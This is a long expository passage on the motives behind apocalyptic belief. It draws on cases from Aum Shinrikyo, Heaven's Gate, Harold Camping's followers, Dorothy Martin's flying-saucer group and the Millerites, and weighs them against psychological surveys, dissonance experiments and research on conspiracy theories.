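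These men had prospects outside Aum, but a young physicist in a Japanese company or university could expect to spend many years near the bottom. Aum gave people like him laboratories, titles and a part in the survival of humanity. Promotion depended on Asahara's opinion of a member's spiritual state, so anyone who voiced a doubt risked his rank. That gave members a strong reason to display belief, and perhaps to avoid examining it. But Asahara may also have promoted members who were already the most devoted.

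Some people may also have stayed in Aum because leaving was dangerous. Wessinger records that members committed murders to prevent defections. Hayashi headed one of Aum's ministries, but he confessed after his arrest and turned against Asahara. His case fits the idea that conviction depends on daily contact with other believers, but it is not strong evidence. A man on trial for murder has other reasons to renounce his teacher, and Hayashi escaped a death sentence partly because he had cooperated.

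Fear explains much less about Heaven's Gate, an American group that Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles formed in the 1970s. Its members believed that a catastrophe would soon destroy life on earth and a spacecraft would take them to a higher level of existence. Wessinger found no sign that members were forced to stay. The leaders taught that only a few people could overcome their human nature, and they encouraged doubters to leave, even giving them money to go. In March 1997, when the comet Hale-Bopp came close to the earth, 39 members killed themselves near San Diego, believing that their souls would board the spacecraft.

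Members other than the two founders had little rank to gain, but the group gave them a new identity. They left their families and jobs, gave up sex, cut their hair alike, took names with the same ending and called their bodies "vehicles". In place of their old family roles, they could see themselves as some of the few people on earth who were ready to leave it. If they stopped believing, they would lose the only identity they had left. This fits the group-identity motive better than a wish for public respect, because the press had mocked them since the 1970s.

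The case is hard to interpret because, for two decades, members whose belief weakened could leave with the leaders' blessing. The 39 who died were what remained of a larger following, and they might have been unusually convinced from the start. Iannaccone's screening would produce the same result even if the haircuts and new names changed nobody's beliefs.

The sociologist Robert Balch joined the group under cover in 1975. He found that recruits first learned to act like converts. Conviction came later, and it rose and fell considerably even while members appeared totally committed. A member with doubts saw only people who seemed to have none, though some of them may have had doubts too and thought that he had none.

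### Do members mean what they say?

If a group rewards belief with friendship and rank, its members have a reason to profess more belief than they hold. Snow and Machalek criticise researchers for treating every member of an unusual religion as a convert, when members' commitment can vary widely. A sacrifice is better evidence of belief than a speech, but a man may sell his house to keep his wife or his friends. To find out what he expects to happen, one would have to offer him a choice in which he would lose something by pretending to believe and gain little.

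In 2011, a group of economists studied whether followers of Harold Camping, the president of the evangelical broadcaster Family Radio, would act on his end-times prediction when money was at stake (Religioscope, *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs*, 2013). Camping had predicted that believers would rise to heaven on 21 May and that the world would end on 21 October. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016), the published study, describes its method as the first to use payments to measure religious beliefs.

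Shortly before the predicted date of 21 May, the researchers offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, when the date would have passed. They offered the same choice to a control group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but had set no date. Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for a moderately larger sum, but nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to $500 later.

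This implies remarkable certainty. The later $500 would be useless if the prophecy came true, so its value to a follower is $500 multiplied by the probability he gives to life going on as usual after 21 May. He should prefer $5 now only if that probability is below 1 per cent. Somebody who gave the prophecy a 95 per cent chance would have valued the later payment at $25 and waited for it.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that these followers were only saying what their friends wanted to hear. A follower who privately expected life to go on as normal in June had good reason to choose the $500. Impatience, lack of money or distrust of the experimenters might make anyone prefer to be paid immediately, but the Adventists had similar reasons and most of them were willing to wait.

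The study covered only a few dozen people, and those who came forward may have been more certain than the average listener to Family Radio. Some may also have refused the later money out of loyalty. Augenblick and colleagues model the demand for faith, following Pascal's argument that belief is a good bet if it might win eternal life. If a follower thought that God would save only those who trusted him completely, accepting a cheque dated after the predicted end of the world could look like a dangerous lapse, and $495 would be a small price for avoiding it. The researchers varied the sums and found that belief did not weaken as it became more expensive, but they could not offer enough money to outweigh the hope of eternal life.

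The choice between two payments also could not show how Camping's followers had become so sure. Elmer followed his friends into a group that promised him a high place in the world to come. After four years he was still devoted to Miss Lee, and he too would probably have taken $5 at once over $500 payable in 1968.

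## What happens to believers when the prophecy fails?

Harold Camping's date passed in May 2011 and the world went on, so the followers who had refused $500 payable in June had to decide what to believe next. A *failed prophecy* is a dated or otherwise checkable prediction that did not come true, and it can help show why people held a belief. Those who believed only because the evidence seemed good should now stop, but those who believed for the sake of friends, rank or a flattering view of themselves still want those things and may look for a way to keep them.

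The best-known theory comes from three American psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they predicted that some believers would respond to a failed prophecy by trying harder to convert other people. They set five conditions. The believers must be deeply convinced, and must have done something for the belief that is hard to undo. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it. Events must refute it in a way the believers can't deny. Each believer must also have the support of other believers.

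The reasoning depends on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one, which people supposedly reduce by changing what they think. Suppose three years pass and Ruth, the bookkeeper, can still see from the train the cities she expected to burn. She can't get back the savings she gave the congregation. If she gives up the belief, she has to think of herself as someone who threw her savings away. To keep it, she needs something to set against the evidence, and new converts would help. The psychologists wrote that if more people could be persuaded, the belief "must, after all, be correct".

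Part of what Ruth wants to avoid is loss of face, the humiliation of admitting a mistake that other people watched her make.

### The flood that did not come

The psychologists tested their prediction on the group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago. Martin believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. One of them claimed to be Jesus, and she came to think she was the reincarnation of the Virgin Mary. In 1954 the messages warned that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former missionaries. Discover puts the group at perhaps ten core members and about twenty less committed sympathisers. The psychologists read about the prophecy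 in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

In their account, the group made one brief effort to publicise the prophecy, in August and September, and then became secretive and turned most reporters away. On 20 December the believers gathered at Martin's house. They took all the metal off their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home". Several times Martin sent them rushing outside to meet a saucer, and none came. Early the next morning she received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. The members then contacted the press themselves, and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and wait for the saucers again.

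The psychologists took this new enthusiasm for publicity as the burst of recruiting they had predicted. They wrote that Martin and the Laugheads still had "firm, unshaken and lasting" faith. They blamed the group's break-up on legal trouble. Martin had fled threats to put her in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children.

Even the book's figures don't show a united group. Of the 33 people who attended meetings at the Laugheads' home in East Lansing, Michigan, the book describes only eight as heavily committed and says eighteen could hardly be called members. One new follower in Chicago went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first disappointment and never returned. But in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, published a year later, Festinger wrote that 25 to 30 people had believed the messages completely. Kelly (2025) points out the contradiction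 in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*.

### The researchers' notes

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. In April and May 1954 Martin recorded messages telling her to look for followers and "spread the news". Other messages made Charles Laughead responsible for publicity and told Lillian to send copies to every flying saucer club she could reach. According to the book, none of the more than fifty people who received Charles's first announcement published it. Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*, which also reported that a book of Martin's teachings was coming. Martin had also been teaching local high-school students, which annoyed their parents and the police.

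The psychologists seem to have judged similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to the house to sell cemetery plots, yet the book treats this period as one of little recruiting. On 18 December an Air Force sergeant got a 90-minute lecture, which the book cites as an example of how hard the group was now working to win converts.

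Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker than the rest. Riecken noted on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and the next day Martin had so many visitors that she was handing them over to lieutenants. But the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so a defender of the book could count this activity as a response to disappointment. That defence doesn't apply to the messages from the spring, the magazine articles, the planned book or the high-school students.

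Kelly's other main finding is about Riecken himself. At a meeting in November, the members meditated until he arrived. Martin introduced him as "Brother Henry", a title she had given nobody else, and asked if he had a message for them. She later told him he was the favourite son of God. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message.

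Riecken used this rank on the night of 20–21 December. Martin had already written one message to explain why nobody had come, and Riecken mocked it as "pretty dense" and left the house. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead spoke at length about what he had given up, saying "I've cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin "brightened up fantastically", Festinger noted, and began to write the message about the light and the cancelled flood.

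Laughead's speech is still good evidence of how he saw his own position, since Riecken asked for reassurance, not a list of sacrifices. But it is poor evidence of how such a group behaves when nobody interferes, because Riecken, whom the members ranked closest to heaven, had rejected one explanation and then restored their confidence just before they got another. Kelly thinks Riecken drove the whole sequence. That may go too far, because Martin had tried to explain the failure before Riecken said anything and would probably have tried again.

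The paid observers also strengthened the group's beliefs. One of them, Liz Williams, told the Laugheads she had dreamed that a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took the unexplained arrival of such people as independent confirmation. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group's members.

The enthusiasm did not last. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found no leadership and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". The group scattered. Martin took the name Sister Thedra and taught new followers in California and the Southwest. After her death, they published 24 volumes of her messages. According to Kelly, none of the volumes defends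 the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it.

Kelly also accuses the psychologists of knowing that their central claims were false. He shows that they left out evidence from their own notes and concealed how much they had interfered. They also seem to have invented an incident in the book, in which a believer would not open a sealed box of Martin's papers even to get his own documents back. The notes show that Riecken had sealed the box himself and given it to one of the paid observers. It is harder to show that they knew they were wrong about the recruiting, because they may have convinced themselves that the calls to the press were decisive.

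### Rank among the chosen

The notes also record what membership offered people. Martin's husband told one observer that his wife "lives by publicity, by being in the limelight as much as she can". Laughead was cheerful about the mocking newspaper stories and remarked that a man with a million dollars couldn't buy such publicity. When five teenage boys came to the house, he told them that they were among the elect and that only 144,000 people would be saved, the number of God's sealed servants in the Book of Revelation. "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?" he said.

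Laughead evidently thought that exclusiveness would appeal to teenagers. The scene shows that he and the others knew how flattering the prophecy was and used this to win people over, though it can't show why he believed it himself. Within the group, some members had higher status than others. The East Lansing members disliked one woman and considered her a "lower vibration", while Brother Henry outranked everybody although he had done almost nothing.

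The husband's remark supports a status motive for Martin, though it is one man's opinion, passed on by an undercover observer. If he was right, the calls to the press on 21 December are more simply explained as Martin again seeking the attention she had always enjoyed. Melton suggested much the same thing in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), forty years before Kelly. But Martin refused most interviews in the days before the predicted flood, when reporters were most interested in her. Kelly answers that the members were busy preparing to leave the planet and the reporters were hostile. Once the members knew they were staying, they had reason to answer the ridicule with their own version of events. This would be an ordinary attempt to save face, which requires no special theory about belief.

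### Other failed dates

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) predicted that believers would keep their faith after a failed prophecy and try harder to recruit others. Later researchers found little support for the prediction about recruitment.

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first follow-up in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal group whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", seemed to predict an imminent nuclear war. Its members expected that a third of the earth would die and that they would receive miraculous healing powers and lead a worldwide campaign of evangelism. They built and stocked fallout shelters, and 135 of them went underground on 4 July. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch and colleagues, 1983) records that 103 stayed for the full 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to come out.

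A few hours later she gathered them in church and asked, "Did you have victory?" They answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They went back over her recorded prophecies, decided that she had never predicted an attack, and concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. Reporters had followed the story throughout, so the group had an audience, but it made no new effort to win converts.

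Kelly cites the case as a failure of both parts of the prediction. Melton treats it as a case of survival, which fits the scene in the church better. Both readings are uncertain, because people who have just spent six weeks in a shelter together may all profess a belief that some of them doubt, and because 32 of the original 135 had already left.

Robert Balch, the sociologist who had gone undercover in Heaven's Gate, and two colleagues studied a small Baha'i sect after it wrongly predicted a catastrophe. According to Kelly's summary of their 1983 study, the group shrank after the failure, and its members became less convinced and less enthusiastic. Joseph Zygmunt found in 1970 that Jehovah's Witnesses, who have predicted the end several times, recruited fewer people after failed dates. In 1989 Richard Singelenberg found the same among Dutch Witnesses who had expected the end in 1975. The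 title of Singelenberg's paper quotes the phrase "It Separated the Wheat From the Chaff", which implies that the people who gave up had never been true believers. Seen that way, a failed date could improve the self-image of those who stayed.

Jehovah's Witnesses survived a failed date without the extra recruiting that was supposed to save the movement, so the reassurance of a sudden influx of converts can't be what kept them together.

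### How many groups survive?

J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, thought that the psychologists had misunderstood what holds these groups together. In his view, a group is rarely organised around a single prediction. Its members also share a worldview, rituals and friendships, which can sustain them when a prediction fails.

Zygmunt had listed three ways of doing this. A group can say it got the date wrong, blame somebody for interfering, or maintain that the event happened, at least in part. Melton considered the third the usual and most lasting solution. Believers say the event happened where nobody can check, a process he called spiritualization, and they comfort one another until the group accepts the new interpretation.

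One of his examples is the Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups that formed around a vision in England in 1961. A Christlike figure had promised to reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Nothing visible happened. Nellie Cain, who led a group in Michigan, wrote that the disappointed had taken the words too literally. A year later she reported that a great outpouring of cosmic energy had been under way for twelve months.

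After Joanna Southcott died in 1814 without giving birth to Shiloh, George Turner took over many of her followers and taught that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. He then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when that prediction failed too. His rival John Wroe did better by saying that Shiloh would come after a period of testing of unspecified length.

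Melton wrote, "Times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups." In 1999 the sociologist of religion Lorne Dawson reviewed the literature and agreed that many groups survive. But he warned against relying on Martin's group, because so many of its members were researchers.

Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that both reviews suffer from *survivorship bias*, the error of judging all groups by those that lasted long enough to be studied. If 100 groups set a date and 80 collapse within a year, a historian fifty years later might find all 20 survivors, which have buildings and archives, but only five of the groups that collapsed. He would then report that 20 of 25 groups, or 80 per cent, survive a failed prophecy, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

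Kelly also says that some of the groups reported to have survived did not. Of the five cases in Melton's article, Kelly finds that two groups broke up at once, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can establish what happened to another. Dawson's list includes a Canadian group that was already defunct according to his own source. Counting only the published case studies, Kelly concludes that the most common outcome is that the group ends.

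This is a serious objection to the claim that groups usually survive, but it does not show that the failed prophecies caused the groups to end, because small groups of this kind seldom last long anyway. Kelly himself quotes Greg Eghigian, a historian of the UFO movement, on local saucer clubs that folded within months because of quarrels over personalities and rank. Most secular communes of the nineteenth century also closed within ten years, though they had made no prophecies. To measure the effect of a failed prophecy, a researcher would have to compare groups that set a date with similar groups that did not.

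Studies that began before the predicted date are the least vulnerable to survivorship bias, because the researchers chose the groups without knowing how things would turn out. The studies of Martin's group and Mrs. Shepard's both began this way. Martin's group dissolved and Mrs. Shepard's stayed together, but two cases are too few to support a general rule about whether groups survive a failed prophecy.

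Kelly found that groups that based their prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's own revelations or psychic powers. This is probably because a Bible reader who gets the date wrong can blame his arithmetic and keep believing in the Bible. Martin couldn't do this, because the date came from the same messages that were her only evidence of contact with spacemen.

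### The Great Disappointment

William Miller's followers are the best-known case of a failed prophecy that left a lasting church. *When Prophecy Fails* says that their movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton replied that the movement had survived, with several million Millerites alive in his own day.

An estimated 50,000 people expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. In Port Gibson, New York, a group waited past midnight in the barn of Hiram Edson, a local leader. At dawn some went home, and Edson asked the others to pray with him. They told God how confused they were until they had persuaded one another that God would show them their mistake. They then went out to visit other disappointed believers, but did not try to convert anybody.

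On the way Edson thought of an answer. Miller's followers had pictured Christ as a high priest who would come out of the temple in heaven and return to earth. Edson turned to the Letter to the Hebrews and concluded that on 22 October Christ had entered the innermost room of that temple for the first time, rather than leaving it, and had work to do there before he came. By this account, Miller's followers were wrong only about what would happen on that date. Nobody on earth could check this explanation, and the people who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists.

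Others set new dates, including one in 1854, and Melton notes that fewer people accepted each successive date. Miller himself wrote, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment."

Melton says that most Millerites gradually came to accept Edson's view. The Adventists' early numbers make this doubtful. The newspaper subscription list that Graybill recovered, from about fifteen years later, has only several hundred names, a small fraction of 50,000 even allowing for missing states and households that shared a copy. The church's millions of members came later, and nearly all of them joined after its founders had explained the failure away. They had staked nothing on 1844, so they had no need to save face. The church's growth is therefore evidence that the new doctrine attracted people, and only the first few hundred or few thousand members are evidence of how believers respond to a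 failed prophecy.

### Replies from defenders of dissonance

Critics of Kelly accept much of what he found in the notes but dispute his conclusions. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting was too narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Gulyas also did not think flaws in one study did much damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance.

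Kelly answers that belief in flying saucers is beside the point. Nobody expected the Millerites to give up Christianity in 1844, only Miller's date, and by the same standard the question is whether Martin kept believing in the flood prophecy. The Laugheads had also been interested in the occult before they met her. Kelly seems to be right on this narrow question. But when Martin and Charles Laughead said that they had never expected a physical rescue, or that only their spirits were lifted, they were reinterpreting the prophecy, as Nellie Cain did in 1967. Kelly counts their remarks as giving up the prophecy, while by Melton's definition they would be a way of saving it. Later events support Kelly, because neither Martin nor Laughead built anything on the new interpretation.

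The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), object that the theory never predicted that a failed prophecy would always strengthen belief, or strengthen it permanently. This is a fair defence of the theory but not of *When Prophecy Fails*, which said that the faith of Martin and the Laugheads was lasting. The Harmon-Joneses also cite a 1975 experiment by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson, in which Christians read an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine afterwards professed a stronger belief in his divinity. This evidence is better controlled than anything from Oak Park, though the participants had not given up their jobs or announced a dated prophecy to the newspapers.

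Most experiments on dissonance don't involve prophecy. In a common design, people write an essay against their own opinion and then say what they think. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated this design with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Most of the laboratories told students that their university was considering higher tuition fees. They told one group to write arguments for the increase. They gave a second group the same task but first said that they were free to refuse. A third group wrote about other policies. The theory predicts that opinions will change most in the second group, because students who agreed to write the essay can't blame the instruction for it.

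Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. Support for the unpopular policy averaged 2.60 among students who had a choice, 2.66 among those who did not, and 2.14 among students who wrote about something else. The gap between 2.60 and 2.14 is about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers were spread), which is small but too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The researchers based their design on a 1983 experiment that had found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

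Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted, which is consistent with the theory. But under the theory, discomfort should also push people towards the opinion they have defended, and the students who felt the most discomfort ended up liking the policy least. This result isn't conclusive, because strong opponents of higher fees might feel worse and also be harder to persuade. The students may also have persuaded themselves just by thinking up arguments, which requires no discomfort.

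The Harmon-Joneses reply that the small shift in opinion confirms one of the theory's predictions. They argue that the test of the other prediction was faulty because students who only received the instruction still felt fairly free, rating their freedom to decline at 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived freedom in the same condition and still claimed to support the theory. They say they have shown that one of the standard demonstrations of dissonance is unreliable, but have not disproved dissonance itself.

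A five-minute essay is weak evidence about how a man reacts after losing his job for a prophecy. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the same replication, discusses people who went through more. Studies of military conscripts did not find that they came to justify what they had been made to do, and students who had harsher fraternity initiations were no more attached to the group than those who had milder ones. If that holds generally, demanding commitments may do more to screen out the half-hearted than to deepen anyone's belief.

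### How far does loss of face explain persistence?

Believers can lose face with outsiders, with one another or in their own eyes. Outsiders generally think better of someone who admits a mistake than of someone who keeps waiting for a failed prophecy to come true. The Adventist farmers of the 1850s lost their neighbours' respect by staying in the movement, so wanting that respect would have been a reason to leave, or at least to stop mentioning the prophecy. Martin seems to have stopped mentioning hers. In a later interview she traced her powers to a miraculous recovery from cancer and left out the flood.

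The respect of fellow believers is a better reason to keep believing, but only while those believers are still around. Edson's friends spent the day after the disappointment visiting one another, and Mrs. Shepard's followers met in church within hours. But Martin's followers were in hiding or on their way home within weeks. Zablocki's study of communes suggests that the friendships may have mattered more than the respect.

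Laughead's speech is the clearest evidence that self-image can sustain a belief. He compared his treatment by the press to the crucifixion and said that he couldn't afford to doubt. But he had other reasons to keep looking for spacemen. Before he met Martin, he had lost his job for promoting such beliefs and then got it back, so he knew both that they could lose him his job and that he had a way to return to ordinary life.

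The people who had exposed themselves most did not generally hold on longest, as they should have if loss of face were the main cause of persistence. Miller had more to lose than anyone in his movement, and he confessed his error. Martin disowned the literal prophecy within about a year. The explanations that lasted among the Millerites and Southcottians came from lesser figures. Edson was a local organiser, and Wroe, who outlasted Turner, had not made the 1814 prophecy of a child. Such men had less to lose from the failure than the original prophet and a good deal to gain by explaining it. Mrs. Shepard is an exception, because she rescued her own prophecy. With so few cases the pattern is only suggestive, but it suggests that the chance to gain status matters at least as much as the fear of losing it.

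Melton wrote that believers who admitted failure would lose both face and their close connection with the cosmos, and for many of them the second loss was probably worse. Edson's group also had a reason not to admit failure that was unrelated to avoiding these losses. They still thought that the Bible was true and that Miller had done his sums correctly, so something must have happened on 22 October.

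Nobody has measured how much face each member of such a group had to lose before the date and then followed them all, including those who left when the prophecy failed. For now, loss of face explains the form the surviving belief takes better than it explains why any belief survives. Believers still hold that they are special but drop the details anyone can check. In 1985 Dorothy Martin was still passing on messages about raging floods that would not harm the servants who obeyed, but the one Melton printed gave no date.

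## What do surveys and experiments show about self-image, status and apocalyptic belief?

Historians have to infer the motives of past believers from letters, membership lists and other people's notes. Psychologists can survey living people about themselves and about the end of the world, then check whether those who want respect, or want to feel special, are more likely to expect it. They can also run experiments in which they strengthen a motive in randomly chosen participants and see whether those people's beliefs change.

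Psychologists have run few surveys or experiments on whether self-image, status and group identity draw people to apocalyptic belief. Most of the evidence on these three motives comes from research on conspiracy theories, a related but different kind of belief.

### Who expects the end?

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) treated apocalyptic belief as several beliefs that can vary separately. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then used it in a main survey of 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main survey's data.

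The questionnaire has 25 items and covers five dimensions of belief. Each participant also answered questions about one type of global risk, such as environmental disaster, nuclear war or unregulated AI. The researchers asked how severe the risk was, how much of it the participant would tolerate, and whether he or she would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending a tenth of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. The table combines the results reported there with those in Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

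| Dimension | What it covers | How people who scored high responded to risks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
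| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether it will turn out to be good or bad | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

About a third of the participants thought the world would end within their lifetime. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults the looser question of whether these are the end times, about four in ten said yes. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, so their answers are weaker evidence of conviction than Harold Camping's followers turning down money.

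The belief that the end is coming is too common to make anyone very unusual. Ruth, the bookkeeper who thinks she alone on the train understands what is coming, probably shares the carriage with a dozen people who also expect the end. She may not know this, so she can still feel special. But if a third of a country holds a belief, an unusually strong wish to stand out is unlikely to be the main reason they hold it.

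None of the five dimensions measures self-image, status or group identity. Personal control comes closest, because feeling that you can influence the end of the world is similar to feeling needed, but people may also feel this way because they vote, campaign or pray. The researchers checked whether other traits could explain their results. Petrova lists neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism among those traits, but doesn't mention self-esteem or a wish for rank. Billet told UC Irvine that socioeconomic status plays an important role, but didn't say in which direction. Socioeconomic status is also the rank a person already has, which is a poor guide to how much more they want.

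Other researchers have left the same gap. An April 2024 study of 2,053 Americans, described on the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, used a five-item "apocalyptic mindset" scale about the future of the world and society's ability to handle its problems.

The survey is more useful for comparing the stories people believe. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to think God would bring about the end and it would be a good thing, while people without a religion rarely did. Believers who expect a good ending presumably expect to be among the saved, which fits the idea that apocalyptic stories flatter the people who believe them. But both religions teach that God will judge the world and reward the faithful, so people who simply accept these teachings would give the same answers.

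People who thought the end of the world would be good gave more support to extreme action against global risks. This puzzled the researchers, since such people might be expected to let the end come. Fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain the result. Part of the explanation may be that the list of extreme actions included overthrowing the government, which could appeal for its own sake to someone who hopes a better order will replace the present one.

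### People who prepare for collapse

Preppers store food, weapons and equipment in case society breaks down. *On Post-Apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs* (Fetterman and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies with a total of 1,034 people, including some preppers. People who believed more strongly in the need to prepare tended to be less agreeable, less humble and more cynical. They also scored higher on *social dominance orientation*, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others.

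The humility result comes closest to direct evidence that apocalyptic belief goes with a flattering self-image, because humility questionnaires typically ask people whether they deserve more respect than others. Social dominance is less closely tied to wanting status, because someone can approve of a hierarchy without wanting a higher place in it.

Some of these results may be due to how the researchers measured prepping beliefs. One questionnaire item, quoted in *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs* (Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge, 2019), is about preparing for collapse by "stockpiling guns and ammunition". A person who expects society to collapse and plans to share a vegetable garden with the neighbours would disagree with it. The questionnaire therefore partly measures distrust of other people, which would be linked to cynicism and low agreeableness whatever people thought about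 the end of the world. Fetterman and colleagues also found that belief in prepping was associated with bad daily experiences and with world political events, as one would expect if people were reacting to danger.

### Does the apocalypse make life more meaningful?

Members of Creative Initiative said their movement had given them a mission in life. A wish for meaning is close to a self-image motive, though not quite the same, and a few experimenters have studied whether this wish leads people to apocalyptic beliefs.

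In a study of 141 students, Kaslon and colleagues threatened some students' sense that life had meaning and strengthened it in the rest, then measured how realistic they found a world-ending event in their own lifetime. Among students who had already felt that their lives lacked meaning, the threatened group found such an event more realistic than the reassured group did. The other students showed no such difference. The result fits the idea that people turn to the apocalypse when they lack meaning. But the study had no control group, so the threat may have had no effect, and the reassurance may have made the end of the world seem less likely.

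In a second study, with 206 students, the researchers did compare the threat with a neutral condition. They predicted that a threat to meaning would strengthen belief in prepping among cynical students and weaken it among less cynical ones. Belief fell among the less cynical students but did not rise significantly among the cynical ones. The researchers called this partial support, but their explanation is meant to show why people take up such beliefs, so it depends mainly on the increase they did not find.

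*An existential function of doomsday*, by Kaslon, tested whether apocalyptic belief gives meaning to people who lack it. Kaslon recruited 202 people online and measured how cynical they were and how much they felt their lives lacked meaning. Some then read an article with evidence that the world would soon end, and others read one about the end of bookstores. He expected the first article to make life feel more meaningful to the dissatisfied people, but the results did not support this.

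This is only weak evidence against the idea. People may read an article without believing it, and reading it doesn't make them part of a congregation or study circle. If Ruth finds meaning in teaching newcomers and singing with friends, an experiment that only showed her the prediction would leave out most of what she gained.

People who are less afraid of death may also find it easier to hold apocalyptic beliefs. The psychologist Lifshin told the news site PsyPost that in five studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. This explanation doesn't depend on people wanting to be special. However, people can accept a scenario calmly without expecting it to happen.

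### Why conspiracy theories are only a proxy

A conspiracy theory is a claim that people have secretly worked together to bring about something harmful. Psychologists have studied belief in such theories far more than belief in the end of the world. They ask people, for example, whether industry suppresses new technology or whether plotters killed Diana, Princess of Wales. Both kinds of belief offer their holders knowledge that most people lack, and both can divide the world into those who see the truth and those who are fooled.

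A person can also hold a conspiracy belief without an apocalyptic one, or the reverse. Someone who thinks plotters killed Princess Diana needn't expect a future catastrophe, and William Miller, who calculated the date of the world's end from the Bible, didn't blame a plot.

*Novel Predictors of COVID-19 Protective Behaviors Among US Adults* measured both kinds of belief in the same people during the pandemic, along with *reactance*, a tendency to resist being told what to do. The correlations among the three ranged from 0.31 to 0.51, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that the three were largely independent. Billet and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since apocalyptic beliefs still predicted people's responses to risk after the analysis accounted for conspiratorial thinking.

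### How much does a correlation of 0.16 explain?

*Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies of conspiracy belief, with 137,406 participants. It sorted the motives for conspiracy belief into three classes: epistemic (understanding and certainty), existential (safety) and social (keeping a good image of oneself and one's groups). The average correlation with conspiracy belief was 0.16 for social motives, the same as for existential motives, and 0.14 for epistemic motives.

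A correlation of 0.16 means that social motives account for less than 3 per cent of the differences between people in conspiracy belief, because the share of variance accounted for is the square of the correlation, here about 0.026. If both motives and beliefs follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with stronger than average social motives will have above-average conspiracy beliefs, compared with about 45 of every 100 people with weaker motives. With no association, the figure would be 50 in each group.

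A weak correlation can matter more at the extremes. Suppose that only the most convinced 2 per cent of people would ever join a movement. Someone with a stronger motive than about 98 per cent of the population would be roughly twice as likely to be among them as someone with an average motive, but would still have less than a 5 per cent chance of being among them. Hong Xiuquan's failed examinations present the same difficulty, since most people with the supposed cause never show the effect.

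Imprecise questionnaires also make correlations look smaller than they are. If 30 per cent of the variation in scores on each questionnaire were random error, a measured correlation of 0.16 would correspond to a true one of about 0.23, which would still account for only about 5 per cent of the variance.

Results also vary greatly around this average. Biddlestone and colleagues calculated that, for about 90 per cent of the motives, a future study could find either a positive or a negative correlation. A researcher needs about 300 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, more than Kaslon had in any of his three studies.

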